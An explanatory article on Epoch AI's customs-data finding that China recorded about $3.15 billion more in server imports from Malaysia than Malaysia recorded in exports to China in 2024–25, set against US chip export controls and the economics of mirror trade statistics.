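# Epoch AI's Trade-Data Evidence of AI Chip Smuggling to China Through Malaysia

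## AI chips, export controls and Malaysia's place in the trade

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese demand continued, and smugglers began supplying the chips. One suspected route runs through Malaysia, which imports AI hardware in very large quantities and whose companies could generally buy it without a US licence until November 2026. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects and publishes data on AI, including chip sales, data centres and model abilities. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published in autumn 2026, its researcher Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the same trade in servers and found a gap of more than $3 billion.

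### The chips and the servers

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once, which is most of the work in training or running a large AI model. The US company Nvidia is the leading designer, and six of its chips matter most here:

- The A100, on sale since 2020, is the oldest.
- The H100 succeeded it in 2022 and became the usual yardstick for computing power. The H200 is a version with more memory.
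- The H20 is a cut-down H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, to stay within US limits.
- The B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation, which came after the H100's and is a good deal faster.

Large buyers rarely buy these chips separately. Assemblers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus mount several of them, usually eight, in an AI server, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Most AI chips cross borders inside these servers. The international system of product codes puts complete computers under heading 8471 and computer parts under heading 8473. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471 and its separate AI accelerators under 8473. Anyone looking for AI chips in customs data therefore has to look mainly at computers.

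Because AI chips differ so much in power, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the conversion, which follows Epoch's method of dividing a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an earlier study of chip smuggling, counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, or a little under a third each. The mixed batches in that study imply about 2.5 H100-equivalents for a B200, if the other chips in them perform like H100s. A server with eight B200s would then equal about 20 H100s. The measure ignores memory speed, so it most understates chips like the H20 that are strong in that respect.

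### US controls on chips for China

Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or users without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the US controls on chips. Its rules still apply after the chips leave the United States, so a company in Malaysia that sends a controlled chip on to China needs a US licence, just as a company in California would.

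The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that in October 2022 the bureau imposed controls on advanced chips for China, including the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with two modified versions, the A800 and H800, which fell outside the rule because Nvidia had cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. They were still capable AI chips, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its language models.

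A second round of controls in October 2023 closed that gap. The bureau now also considered a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly computing power relative to chip size. This brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The bureau also extended licence requirements to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever they operated. A Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to receive H100s, while a Malaysian-owned company did not.

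Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits and announced it in November 2023. It has fewer cores than the H100 but keeps fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. According to Epoch AI, China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States intervened. That bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each. An actual H100 cost about $25,000, based on other figures in the study. The comparison is crude because it ignores the H20's memory, but it helps explain why Chinese buyers who could lawfully get H20s would still pay a premium for smuggled chips.

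In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too, and shipments stopped for about three months. Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts that the Trump administration assured Nvidia in July that it could resume. The government had changed how it treated licence applications, but Nvidia still needed licences. According to the Congressional Research Service, the approvals of August 2025 required that 15% of the proceeds go to the US government. By then, Chinese regulators had raised security concerns about the H20, and China had restricted its import.

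In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three groups. Most countries, including Malaysia, were in the middle group, which had limits on how much computing power each company could send to each country. The scheme was due to start on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced its withdrawal that month and never enforced it. Companies had reason to expect the rule for four months, which may have affected when they bought chips.

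The rules for China loosened further before late 2026. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures and screens its own customers, and that an independent party in the United States has tested the product. In late February, two months after the president's decision, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported the official's statement that no sales had taken place. Beijing also had reservations. In July, The Star's *Why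 China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) described a change of course there, which analysts saw as temporary relief for Chinese firms short of training capacity.

By late 2026, the H200 could lawfully enter China under certain conditions. The January announcement did not mention the B200 or the B300. In November, the United States also added a licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia.

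Epoch's customs comparison covers 2024 and 2025, before any of the 2026 changes. During those two years, H100, H200 and Blackwell servers could not lawfully enter China without a US licence, but H20 servers could until April 2025. An AI server that arrived in China from Malaysia in mid-2024, for example, was therefore not necessarily contraband. Determining whether it was requires knowing which chips it held, and customs codes for computers do not identify the chips.

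### Sending chips on and renting them out

Diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities. Re-export means sending imported goods on to another country without substantially changing them, and it is not improper in itself. A Malaysian distributor that imports ordinary office servers and sells some of them to a customer in China is re-exporting them. If a company tells Nvidia or Supermicro that its servers are for a data centre in Malaysia and then ships them to China, it is both re-exporting and diverting them. Servers can also be diverted without leaving the country that imported them, if they go to a user other than the one declared.

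In transit, goods pass through one country on the way to another without entering the first country's market. Transshipment is transit in which the goods also change ships, aircraft or trucks. The goods may spend only hours or days in the country.

In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers in transit between two Asian countries. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they had been declared as electric components to avoid detection. By then, Malaysia had required permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips for over a year. The false declaration would have hidden the re-export from the permit system and put the servers under the wrong code in the trade statistics.

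Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without smuggling them, by renting. A data centre in Malaysia buys AI servers, keeps them, and sells computing time to a customer in China over the internet. Epoch AI describes this arrangement as generally permitted under the US rules in force in April 2026, subject to restrictions on end use and screening against sanctions lists. The Diffusion Rule would have limited it, but the government never enforced that rule, and new restrictions on remote access came only in November 2026, so renting was mostly allowed throughout 2024 and 2025.

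According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with data on hard drives instead of sending it over the internet. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Malaysia's government was checking the reports in June (Fortune, 2025). Because the servers stayed in Malaysia under this arrangement, Chinese customs would have had no server to record.

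Smuggling and renting affect trade data differently. An AI server smuggled into China may appear in China's import figures if someone declares it on arrival, while a server that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia appears in Malaysia's import figures but not in China's. Renting can therefore explain a large Malaysian figure for imports from Taiwan, but not a large Chinese figure for imports from Malaysia.

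### Why so many servers go to Malaysia

Malaysia has become one of the main places in Asia to build data centres. Much of the construction is in Johor, the southern state across a narrow strait from Singapore. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. The industry depends heavily on American chips. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) reports that when tighter US controls seemed likely in November 2026, banking executives said about half of all financing deals for upcoming projects had halted.

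Taiwanese companies build a large share of the world's AI servers, and Taiwan's export records show how fast the trade grew. The monthly figures below come from Taiwan's International Trade Administration, as reported by Tom's Hardware after the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim drew attention to them.

| Taiwan's exports to Malaysia | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (heading 8471) | $3.4 million | $402 million | $1,874 million |
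| Computer parts (heading 8473) | $27 million | $15 million | $61 million |

Malaysia's computer imports rose 366% between March 2024 and March 2025. The percentage rise since March 2023 means little because imports were so small then. Malaysia was buying mostly finished machines. Imports of parts also grew, but in March 2025 they were worth only about 3% as much as the computers.

These figures are for heading 8471, which covers computers of every kind, from cheap laptops and tablets to AI servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. The Taiwanese data do not break this category down further. Still, adding almost $1.5 billion to a single month's trade would take an implausible number of extra laptops. AI servers are by far the most likely explanation for most of the increase, though the data do not show their exact share.

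Taiwan's exports to other markets also grew. The Taipei Times (2025) reported finance ministry figures showing that Taiwan exported $55.6 billion to the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia in the first half of 2025, up 31.4% on a year earlier, partly because of computing and communications goods. Exports to the United States rose faster, by 51.4%, on demand for AI and high-performance computing. Some growth in server shipments to Malaysia was to be expected in a year when buyers in many places wanted the same machines.

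Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia first rose sharply in December 2023, shortly after the second round of US controls, and the timing has attracted suspicion. The controls gave smugglers a reason to divert chips to China, which may account for some of the servers. They also gave Chinese companies a reason to rent capacity abroad, which would have raised Malaysia's imports too. According to media reports cited by Tom's Hardware, Chinese clients are the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres. The Diffusion Rule may also have contributed to the peak in March 2025, since companies that expected limits from 15 May would have wanted their servers delivered before then.

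At the March 2025 rate, Taiwan would have sent Malaysia about $22 billion of computers in a year. Investment in the building boom has totalled nearly $100 billion since 2021, or roughly $20 billion a year. The two figures are close enough that it is at least conceivable that most of the servers went into Malaysian data centres. The comparison supports no stronger conclusion, because the investment total also has to pay for land, buildings and power, and a single month, possibly a peak, is a poor guide to a year.

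In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the US had asked the country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). US officials were worried that servers bound for data centres might "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules.

Taiwan's figures cannot show whether servers were being diverted to China, because they cover only shipments into Malaysia. A server that stays in Johor for five years adds as much to them as one that leaves for China within a week. Large imports show that Malaysia had plenty of servers that someone could have diverted. Finding out whether any went on to China requires records of what left Malaysia and what arrived in China from there.

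## What Epoch AI found in the two customs records

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Juniewicz reported this gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page dates the analysis to 17 September 2026, less than five months after Juniewicz's longer study of chip smuggling.

### The size of the gap

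More precisely, Chinese customs recorded $3.75 billion of servers. Malaysian customs recorded $0.6 billion, about 16% of that, which leaves a trade gap of about $3.15 billion.

Epoch's phrase "more than $3 billion" holds despite rounding. A Malaysian total of "$0.6 billion" could be anything from $0.55 billion to $0.65 billion, which would put the gap between $3.1 billion and $3.2 billion.

Higher prices on the Chinese side could explain only part of the difference. Epoch AI notes in its April study that smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. If every server in Malaysia's export record doubled in price on the way to China, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $1.2 billion, and about $2.55 billion would still be unexplained. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes. Exporters may have declared servers at a small fraction of their value, as another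 product, or for another destination. Some servers may have left Malaysia without entering its export statistics. Chinese customs may also have attributed servers to Malaysia that came from somewhere else.

Malaysia imported more than enough computers to supply this trade. At the March 2025 rate, Taiwan's computer shipments to Malaysia would add up to the entire two-year gap in about seven weeks.

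Epoch's title refers to chips, but the customs figures are for servers. A server's price also covers its other components and assembly, so $3.15 billion of AI servers would contain somewhat less than that in AI chips. The April study uses "chips" just as loosely when it describes a case involving $2.5 billion of diverted servers.

### What customs totals contain

Published trade statistics are sums of individual declarations. They normally give the value of each type of product that one country traded with another in a given month or year, and often its weight or quantity. They do not name the sellers or buyers, or identify the chips inside a computer.

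They also have no category for AI servers, so an analyst has to pick the closest product codes. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data website OEC, counts servers under code 847180, "other automatic data processing machines", and AI chips under 854231, the code for processors and controllers. By these definitions, the world imported $35 billion of servers and $304 billion of chips in 2023. The chip figure is a poor measure of trade in AI chips because it includes processors for phones, cars and household appliances. The server code is narrower but misses some servers, which fall under 847150, the code for processing units. The total for servers therefore depends on which codes the analyst includes, and two countries' totals may not be comparable if they classify the same machine differently.

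The discrepancy is visible only when the two countries' records are kept separate. OEC takes its figures from BACI, which combines the exporter's and importer's reports of each trade flow into a single estimate. That is convenient for measuring world trade, but it would have hidden Epoch's finding by replacing the $3.8 billion and $0.6 billion figures with one number.

C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These shipment records are much more direct evidence of diversion than a difference between national totals, because they cover particular goods on particular routes. C4ADS also found that most of the institutions buying restricted chips had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

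However, C4ADS's 50 shipments were worth only about $13.4 million in total. Even if all of them had gone through Malaysia, they would account for less than 0.5% of Epoch's gap, and they provide no information about the contents of the shipments behind the rest. Shipment records can't be expected to account for the whole gap, because investigators can recognise a restricted chip only when the paperwork contains some evidence of it.

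The servers that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026 were worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune. About 260 consignments of that value would account for the gap, or roughly one every three days for two years. At the average value of the shipments C4ADS found, about $270,000, it would take more than 11,000. If smuggling does explain most of the gap, large consignments probably made up much of it.

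### What "consistent with" smuggling means

Juniewicz published the finding under two slightly different titles, both containing the words "consistent with". The phrase means that smuggling servers from Malaysia to China would be expected to produce customs records like these, but something else might have produced them too. To say that the data *show* smuggling, Epoch would have had to rule out other explanations, and two countries' records of the same trade often differ for ordinary reasons.

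For the entire $3.15 billion to be smuggled AI hardware, several things would have to be true:

- The servers really came to China from Malaysia.
- They held AI chips, and were not ordinary office or storage servers.
- Those chips were ones that US rules restricted at the time, which excludes any H20s that arrived before April 2025.
- The US government had not licensed the shipments.

The Chinese total is direct evidence for the first point, although Malaysia's record conflicts with it. The customs totals provide no direct evidence for the other three points, which need other support, such as the strong Chinese demand for restricted chips and court cases about servers that took similar routes.

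In the April study, Epoch AI defines smuggled chips and servers as those that someone physically moved into China in violation of US export controls, which excludes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. It points out that selling such chips is not illegal within China. A Chinese importer would thus have little reason to hide an H100 server from Chinese customs. The exporter in Malaysia would have good reason to hide it, since an honest declaration could help US investigators find the shipment. From 2025 the exporter might also have wanted to avoid Malaysia's new permit requirement. These incentives make smuggling a natural explanation for why the Chinese figure is larger than the Malaysian one.

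It also explains why the gap is a better guide than the $3.8 billion that Chinese customs recorded. If a Malaysian distributor openly sells $10 million of office servers to a Chinese customer, the sale should appear in both records and cancel out. The remainder should be mostly trade that one side didn't record or the two sides recorded differently.

The cancellation is imperfect, so smuggling through Malaysia could exceed $3.15 billion. An exporter could have accurately declared a server full of H100s as a computer, which would put it in Malaysia's $0.6 billion. Servers that smugglers misdeclared in both countries would add nothing to the gap. Smuggling could also be less than $3.15 billion, because some or even most of the difference could come from lawful trade that the two countries recorded differently.

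### How the finding relates to Epoch's earlier estimate

The customs comparison is especially useful as a check on Epoch AI's April study, which relied instead on indictments and press investigations. Together, these alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced that figure to allow for allegations that might be false or overstated and for chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about 25% of diversion had come to light, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

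A second calculation in the same study started from vendors inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then scaled up the result because it thought only about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such vendors.

| Epoch's April 2026 estimates of smuggling through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
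|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. But the ranges are very wide, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Each chip in a known case represents 1.25 smuggled chips if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, and ten if they detect 10%.

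The customs comparison does not need an assumption about detection, because it includes servers that Chinese customs recorded even if no prosecutor or journalist ever heard of them. However, it does not show which chips were involved, as indictments and press reports often do. The two approaches are prone to different errors, so each lends the other some support. That support is limited because the April study covers smuggling by every route, while the customs comparison covers only trade recorded as coming from Malaysia. Adding the results together would double-count any smuggled servers behind the Malaysian gap, since they belong to the total that the April study was trying to estimate.

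The gap also matters to anyone who uses trade data to locate the world's AI chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced a tool for this purpose, the AI Chip Imports explorer, by Lucio Melito and Juniewicz. Using the explorer, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An estimate based on Malaysia's export figures would place $3.15 billion of servers in Malaysia, whereas one based on China's import figures would place them in China.

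## How comparing two countries' trade records can reveal hidden trade

The exporting country's customs service normally records a lawful shipment when it leaves, and the importing country's customs service records it when it arrives. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics. Ndikumana (2016), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries*, traces the idea of comparing them to an 1885 work by Ferraris. Ferraris proposed that country A's recorded exports to country B should match country B's recorded imports from country A.

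Two countries' records of the same trade rarely agree exactly, partly because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not. But a large mismatch can also arise when someone lies to only one of the two customs services.

### Measuring the gap

An analyst chooses an exporting country, an importing country, a product code and a period, then looks up the value of imports that the importing country recorded (*M*) and the value of exports that the exporting country recorded (*X*). The simplest measure of the gap is *M* − *X*. By this measure, Juniewicz found a gap of $3.15 billion for servers going from Malaysia to China in 2024–25.

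A dollar figure is useful for judging how much trade might be hidden, but less useful for comparing one trade with another, because a 5% discrepancy in a huge trade can be larger in dollars than a tenfold discrepancy in a small one. For comparisons, economists usually take the natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(*M*/*X*). The result is zero if the records agree, about 0.7 if the importing country recorded twice as much as the exporting country, and about −0.7 if it recorded half as much.

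For Malaysia and China, the log gap is ln(3.75/0.6) = ln(6.25), or about 1.8. Rounding in Malaysia's $0.6 billion figure matters little, since the gap stays between about 1.75 and 1.92.

### Which side has a reason to hide

Suppose a company ships $10 million of goods to a country with a high tariff. The importer declares only $6 million to reduce the tariff, while the exporter, who has nothing to gain by lying, declares the full amount. The gap, which is recorded imports minus recorded exports, is -$4 million. Now suppose there is no tariff, but the exporting country bans the export. The exporter declares only $2 million of the goods, while the importer declares all $10 million. The gap is now +$8 million.

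Traders have other reasons to lie. Nitsch (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, describes Turkish companies in the early 1980s that inflated or invented exports to collect subsidies. Madagascar exempted fertilisers, books and some cereals from import taxes, and it recorded much higher imports of these goods than other countries recorded sending there. Importers had apparently declared taxed goods as exempt ones.

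| Who misdeclares, and why | Effect on the records | Recorded imports minus recorded exports |
|---|---|---|
| An importer avoiding a tariff | Imports too low | Negative |
| An exporter avoiding an export ban | Exports too low | Positive |
| An exporter claiming subsidies | Exports too high | Negative |
| An importer moving money abroad, or passing off taxed goods as exempt ones | Imports too high | Positive |
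| An exporter naming a false destination | Exports too high for the declared destination, too low for the real one | Negative for the declared destination, positive for the real one |

The trade gap between Malaysia and China is positive, meaning that recorded imports exceed recorded exports. When such a gap is larger than freight and insurance costs could plausibly explain, the exporter may have hidden exports by declaring too little, or the importer may have inflated imports by declaring too much. According to Ndikumana, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati pointed out this ambiguity in 1967. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing what each side stood to gain.

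### Missing imports in Turkey and China

Bhagwati used mirror statistics to look for false invoicing in a 1964 study of Turkey. According to Ndikumana's summary, importers understated the value of high-tariff products much more than that of low-tariff products. This comparison is more informative than the size of any one gap. Poor record-keeping could lower the import figures for all products, but it is hard to see why it would lower them most where tariffs were highest.

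Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, applied the same idea to trade between Hong Kong and mainland China. They compared Hong Kong's recorded exports with China's recorded imports for 1,663 products in 1998 and matched each product with its Chinese tariff and value-added tax. For each extra percentage point of tax, recorded imports were about 3% lower relative to recorded exports.

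In 1996, for example, China's tax rates within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between the two countries' trade records was 64% higher for the items with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. After China introduced uniform rates for furniture in 1997, that difference shrank to about 3%.

Fisman and Wei also found that more imports went missing when similar products carried lower taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring goods under the codes for those products. For products entirely exempt from tariffs, the tax rate had no effect on how much went missing. This is strong evidence that the missing imports were due to tax evasion, because the pattern disappeared where importers had nothing to gain from misreporting.

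The average gap in the same data is misleading on its own. For the average product, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded in direct exports to China, which is the opposite of what tax evasion produces. Fisman and Wei attribute this to Chinese customs wrongly listing Hong Kong as the origin of some goods that had only passed through it. When they excluded the products that Hong Kong mostly re-exported for others, the average gap changed sign.

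This matters for the servers because Malaysia, too, imports many goods made elsewhere. A positive gap in China's trade with such a place can come from a mistake about where the goods originated, even if nobody in Malaysia hid anything.

### Smuggled antiques

The closest parallel to the chip trade comes from a study of antiques. Most countries restrict the export of antiques, and many require a permit. The United States does not generally treat an antique as contraband just because it left another country illegally. It also charges no tariff on antiques, and its customs service can seize goods that an importer declares falsely. Exporters therefore have a reason to lie about antiques that importers have a reason to declare truthfully.

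*The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (Fisman and Wei, 2009) compared US records of antiques imported from 162 countries between 1996 and 2005 with those countries' records of antiques exported to the United States. The average log gap was 3.83. More corrupt countries had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.52 in 2000, presumably because smugglers there could bribe customs officers more easily. The gap was also larger for countries whose older art was among the highlights of the Metropolitan Museum in New York, a rough sign that they had antiques worth smuggling. The link with corruption also appeared in the imports of Canada, Germany, Switzerland and Britain.

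To check whether corrupt countries simply kept bad records, Fisman and Wei repeated the exercise with toys, which also entered the United States tariff-free but nobody had reason to smuggle out. The size of the gap for toys was unrelated to corruption.

Toys nonetheless had an average log gap of 0.98, which corresponds to the United States recording about 2.7 times as much as the exporting country. The gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.66. The log gap between Malaysia and China is 1.8, or about a sixfold difference, which is only about half a standard deviation above the average for toys. A gap of that size is therefore not remarkable by itself.

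The comparison is somewhat unfair to Epoch, since many of the toy exporters were small countries where a few misrecorded shipments could change the ratio several-fold, while a $3 billion discrepancy needs a larger cause. But the comparison still shows why Fisman and Wei declined to estimate the total value of smuggled antiques from their data. They wrote that recorded imports exceed recorded exports for most goods, and that they were interested in what correlated with the gap rather than in its size.

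Researchers still use the method for art. Acciai, Belloni and colleagues applied it to Italy's trade in cultural goods from 1994 to 2023. When partner countries consistently recorded more imports from Italy than Italy recorded as exports to them, the researchers treated the gap as a sign of hidden or illicit trade.

### Goods that vanished on the way to Russia's neighbours

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union and other governments banned exporting many goods to Russia. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) examines the exports that European countries then recorded to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods from Europe can reach them overland through Russia.

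From 2017 to 2021, the two sides' records nearly matched. In 2022, the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. In both years, more than $2 billion of goods left Europe for the three countries but did not appear in their import records. A large share of those goods likely stayed in Russia.

The gap here is negative because the lie was about the destination. European exporters declared the goods as exports to Kazakhstan, perhaps sometimes without knowing where they would end up, but Kazakh customs officers had nothing to record because the goods never arrived.

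Chupilkin and colleagues had good reasons for attributing the change to sanctions:

- It began in the year the sanctions did, after five years of stability.
- It was larger for goods under sanctions. The ratio fell by about 30% more for industrial goods, and by 18% more for goods with both civilian and military uses, than for goods that were not under sanctions.
- For Russia's other neutral neighbours, the drop was only about a tenth as large.
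- After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the missing trade in those goods declined somewhat relative to other goods.

*Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, estimates that vanished goods made up about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries. Together with goods that reached those countries and then went on to Russia, they offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact overall, but more than 50% for many individual products.

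In this case the researchers relied on a change in the ratio rather than its level, because ordinary discrepancies tend to persist from year to year. A total for 2024–25 cannot show whether the gap between Malaysia's and China's records opened when smugglers gained a reason to use the route. That requires yearly or monthly figures, ideally starting before October 2022. False destinations would also distort the records. If an exporter in Malaysia declared servers as bound for another Asian country but sent them to China, Malaysia's recorded exports to that country would be too high, and its recorded exports to China would be too low by about the same amount.

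### Objections to the method

Mirror statistics have been most controversial when researchers use them to estimate how much money leaves poor countries illegally. Nitsch reviewed these estimates for the Center for Global Development, a US think tank, and concluded that they depend so heavily on their assumptions that believing them is largely a matter of faith.

Nitsch also objects that the method assumes one side of each transaction is declared honestly. Researchers often justify this by comparing developing countries only with rich ones, whose statistics they consider reliable. But Tandon and Rao (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing*, found large gaps between rich countries too, so an analyst cannot simply assume that the rich country's figure is correct. Nitsch does accept the assumption for antiques, where the law gives each side a clear and different incentive. The chip comparison has to meet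 the same standard, which depends on the incentives of shippers and importers rather than on whether China or Malaysia has the better statistics office.

He also objects to the use of totals. Ideally, an investigator would match each export declaration with the import declaration for the same goods and see what differs. In a total, an overstated shipment can cancel out an understated one. Misclassified goods can also inflate an estimate. A server declared as a "part" on export and a "server" on import creates a gap in both categories, so an analyst who adds up gaps for many products would count it twice. Epoch's comparison avoids this double counting because it considers only servers, but the rest of his objection to totals applies fully.

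Ndikumana, who estimated false invoicing in five commodity-exporting countries for the UN's trade and development body, defends the method against two common objections. Researchers usually allow 10% for freight and insurance, which he finds reasonable because the actual figures for South Africa and Zimbabwe averaged 11% and 13%. He also argues that goods that leave in one year and arrive in the next distort annual figures little, because those carried over at the end of a year roughly offset those carried over at its start. Both replies are good ones for the servers. Adding 10% to Malaysia's exports would explain only $0.06 billion of the $3.15 billion.

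Even a very large gap between two countries' trade records does not prove deception, because it can result from confusion over how goods are categorized or which country they went to. South Africa recorded its exports of monetary gold without assigning them to any destination, so other countries recorded far more gold arriving from South Africa than it recorded sending to them. That gap could be mistaken for smuggling on a vast scale. Zambia recorded Switzerland as the buyer of 51% of its copper, while Switzerland recorded no copper from Zambia, probably because Swiss trading companies bought the copper and had it delivered elsewhere.

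### What shippers in Malaysia had to fear

The argument from incentives first requires that people sending restricted servers from Malaysia to China had a reason to deceive Malaysian customs. They had a reason to deceive the Americans. An export declaration naming a buyer in Shanghai would have exposed a company that had told Supermicro its servers were for a data centre in Johor, and Supermicro could then have stopped selling to it.

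But Malaysian customs officers do not enforce US law, and Malaysia's own permit requirement began only in 2025. Throughout 2024, an exporter who declared a restricted server honestly risked the information reaching the United States, while one who declared it falsely broke Malaysian customs rules as well as American ones. Some may have decided that honesty was safer, or not thought about it. The incentive to lie became much stronger once exporters needed a permit, so if concealment explains the gap, Malaysia's records should show a smaller share of the trade after that.

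Two seizures provide direct evidence that some exporters lied. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, which the shippers had declared as "computer components" for re-export to another destination in Asia. A customs official said the papers listed Malaysia as a transit point to get around restrictions. The servers were worth RM52.9 million, or about RM735,000 each. The servers in the October 2026 seizure that Fortune described also had a false label. Both seizures came after the permit requirement, so they are weaker evidence about 2024.

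If the 72 servers had left Malaysia under that description, its trade statistics would probably have counted them as parts. If many exporters labelled servers as parts and the importers then declared them as servers, Malaysia would have recorded more exports of computer parts to China than China recorded as imports. An analyst could look for this surplus, much as Fisman and Wei looked for goods that importers had misclassified under a code with a lower tax.

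### Whether importers in China would tell the truth

The other half of the argument concerns the importer, who could lawfully resell the chips within China, as Epoch AI notes. Sellers there advertise restricted chips openly, which suggests they do not fear the Chinese authorities. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a US think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, the quantities implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers these claims unreliable. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, also found companies advertising restricted chips on their websites and in product catalogues.

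However, Epoch's statement is about selling, and importing has its own rules. An importer has to declare what the goods are and what they are worth, and pay any tax due. A false declaration can be an offence even if the goods are legal to own. The key question is whether importers had enough to gain from making a false declaration.

China charges no tariff on computers, under a World Trade Organization agreement on information technology, but it charges 13% value-added tax on imports, or $39,000 on a $300,000 server. Fisman and Wei noted that China punished customs evasion by confiscating the goods and imposing a fine. Even without the fine, an importer who had more than a 13% chance of losing the server by evading the tax would do better to pay it.

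A reseller that reports its sales saves nothing by evading the tax at the border. Suppose it sells the $300,000 server for $450,000 and owes 13% on the sale, or $58,500. If it paid $39,000 at the border, it can deduct that and pay the remaining $19,500. If it hid the import, it has nothing to deduct and pays the full $58,500. The reseller gains only if it also hides the sale, which is harder when the customer is a business, because businesses usually want an official tax invoice to claim their own deduction.

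So an importer had less reason to lie than an exporter, but the same crate has to pass through both countries' customs. If it left Malaysia as "computer components", someone had to replace the papers before declaring it in China as a server. That is possible, and Fisman and Wei described traders changing the labels on Taiwanese goods in Hong Kong warehouses in the 1990s. But it is extra work, so some smugglers may have kept the false description all the way. CNAS mentions smugglers who relabelled shipments as tea or toys. A server still declared as tea on arrival would be missing from both countries' figures for servers.

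Importers may also have become less willing to declare chips truthfully in the second half of 2025, when China first restricted imports of the H20 and then began checking shipments for Nvidia chips at customs.

Importers declared $3.75 billion worth of servers to Chinese customs as coming from Malaysia. The incentives make it plausible that some of these importers were smugglers. But the incentives don't show what share of the declarations came from smugglers, because companies importing ordinary servers had just as much reason to declare them truthfully.

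Some importers may also have had a reason to overstate the value of their goods. China limits how much money people can move abroad, and one way around the limits is to overpay a foreign supplier, who then puts the difference in a foreign bank account. Nitsch observes that importers typically inflate values for goods with low or zero tariffs, since this costs them little in extra duty, and servers are such goods. But inflated prices, like resale mark-ups, could plausibly explain only part of a sixfold difference. Comparing quantities would help show how much. If China also recorded several times as many servers as Malaysia did, by number or by weight, most of the difference must come from shipments that are missing from Malaysia's record of exports to China.

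## Ordinary reasons why the two records differ

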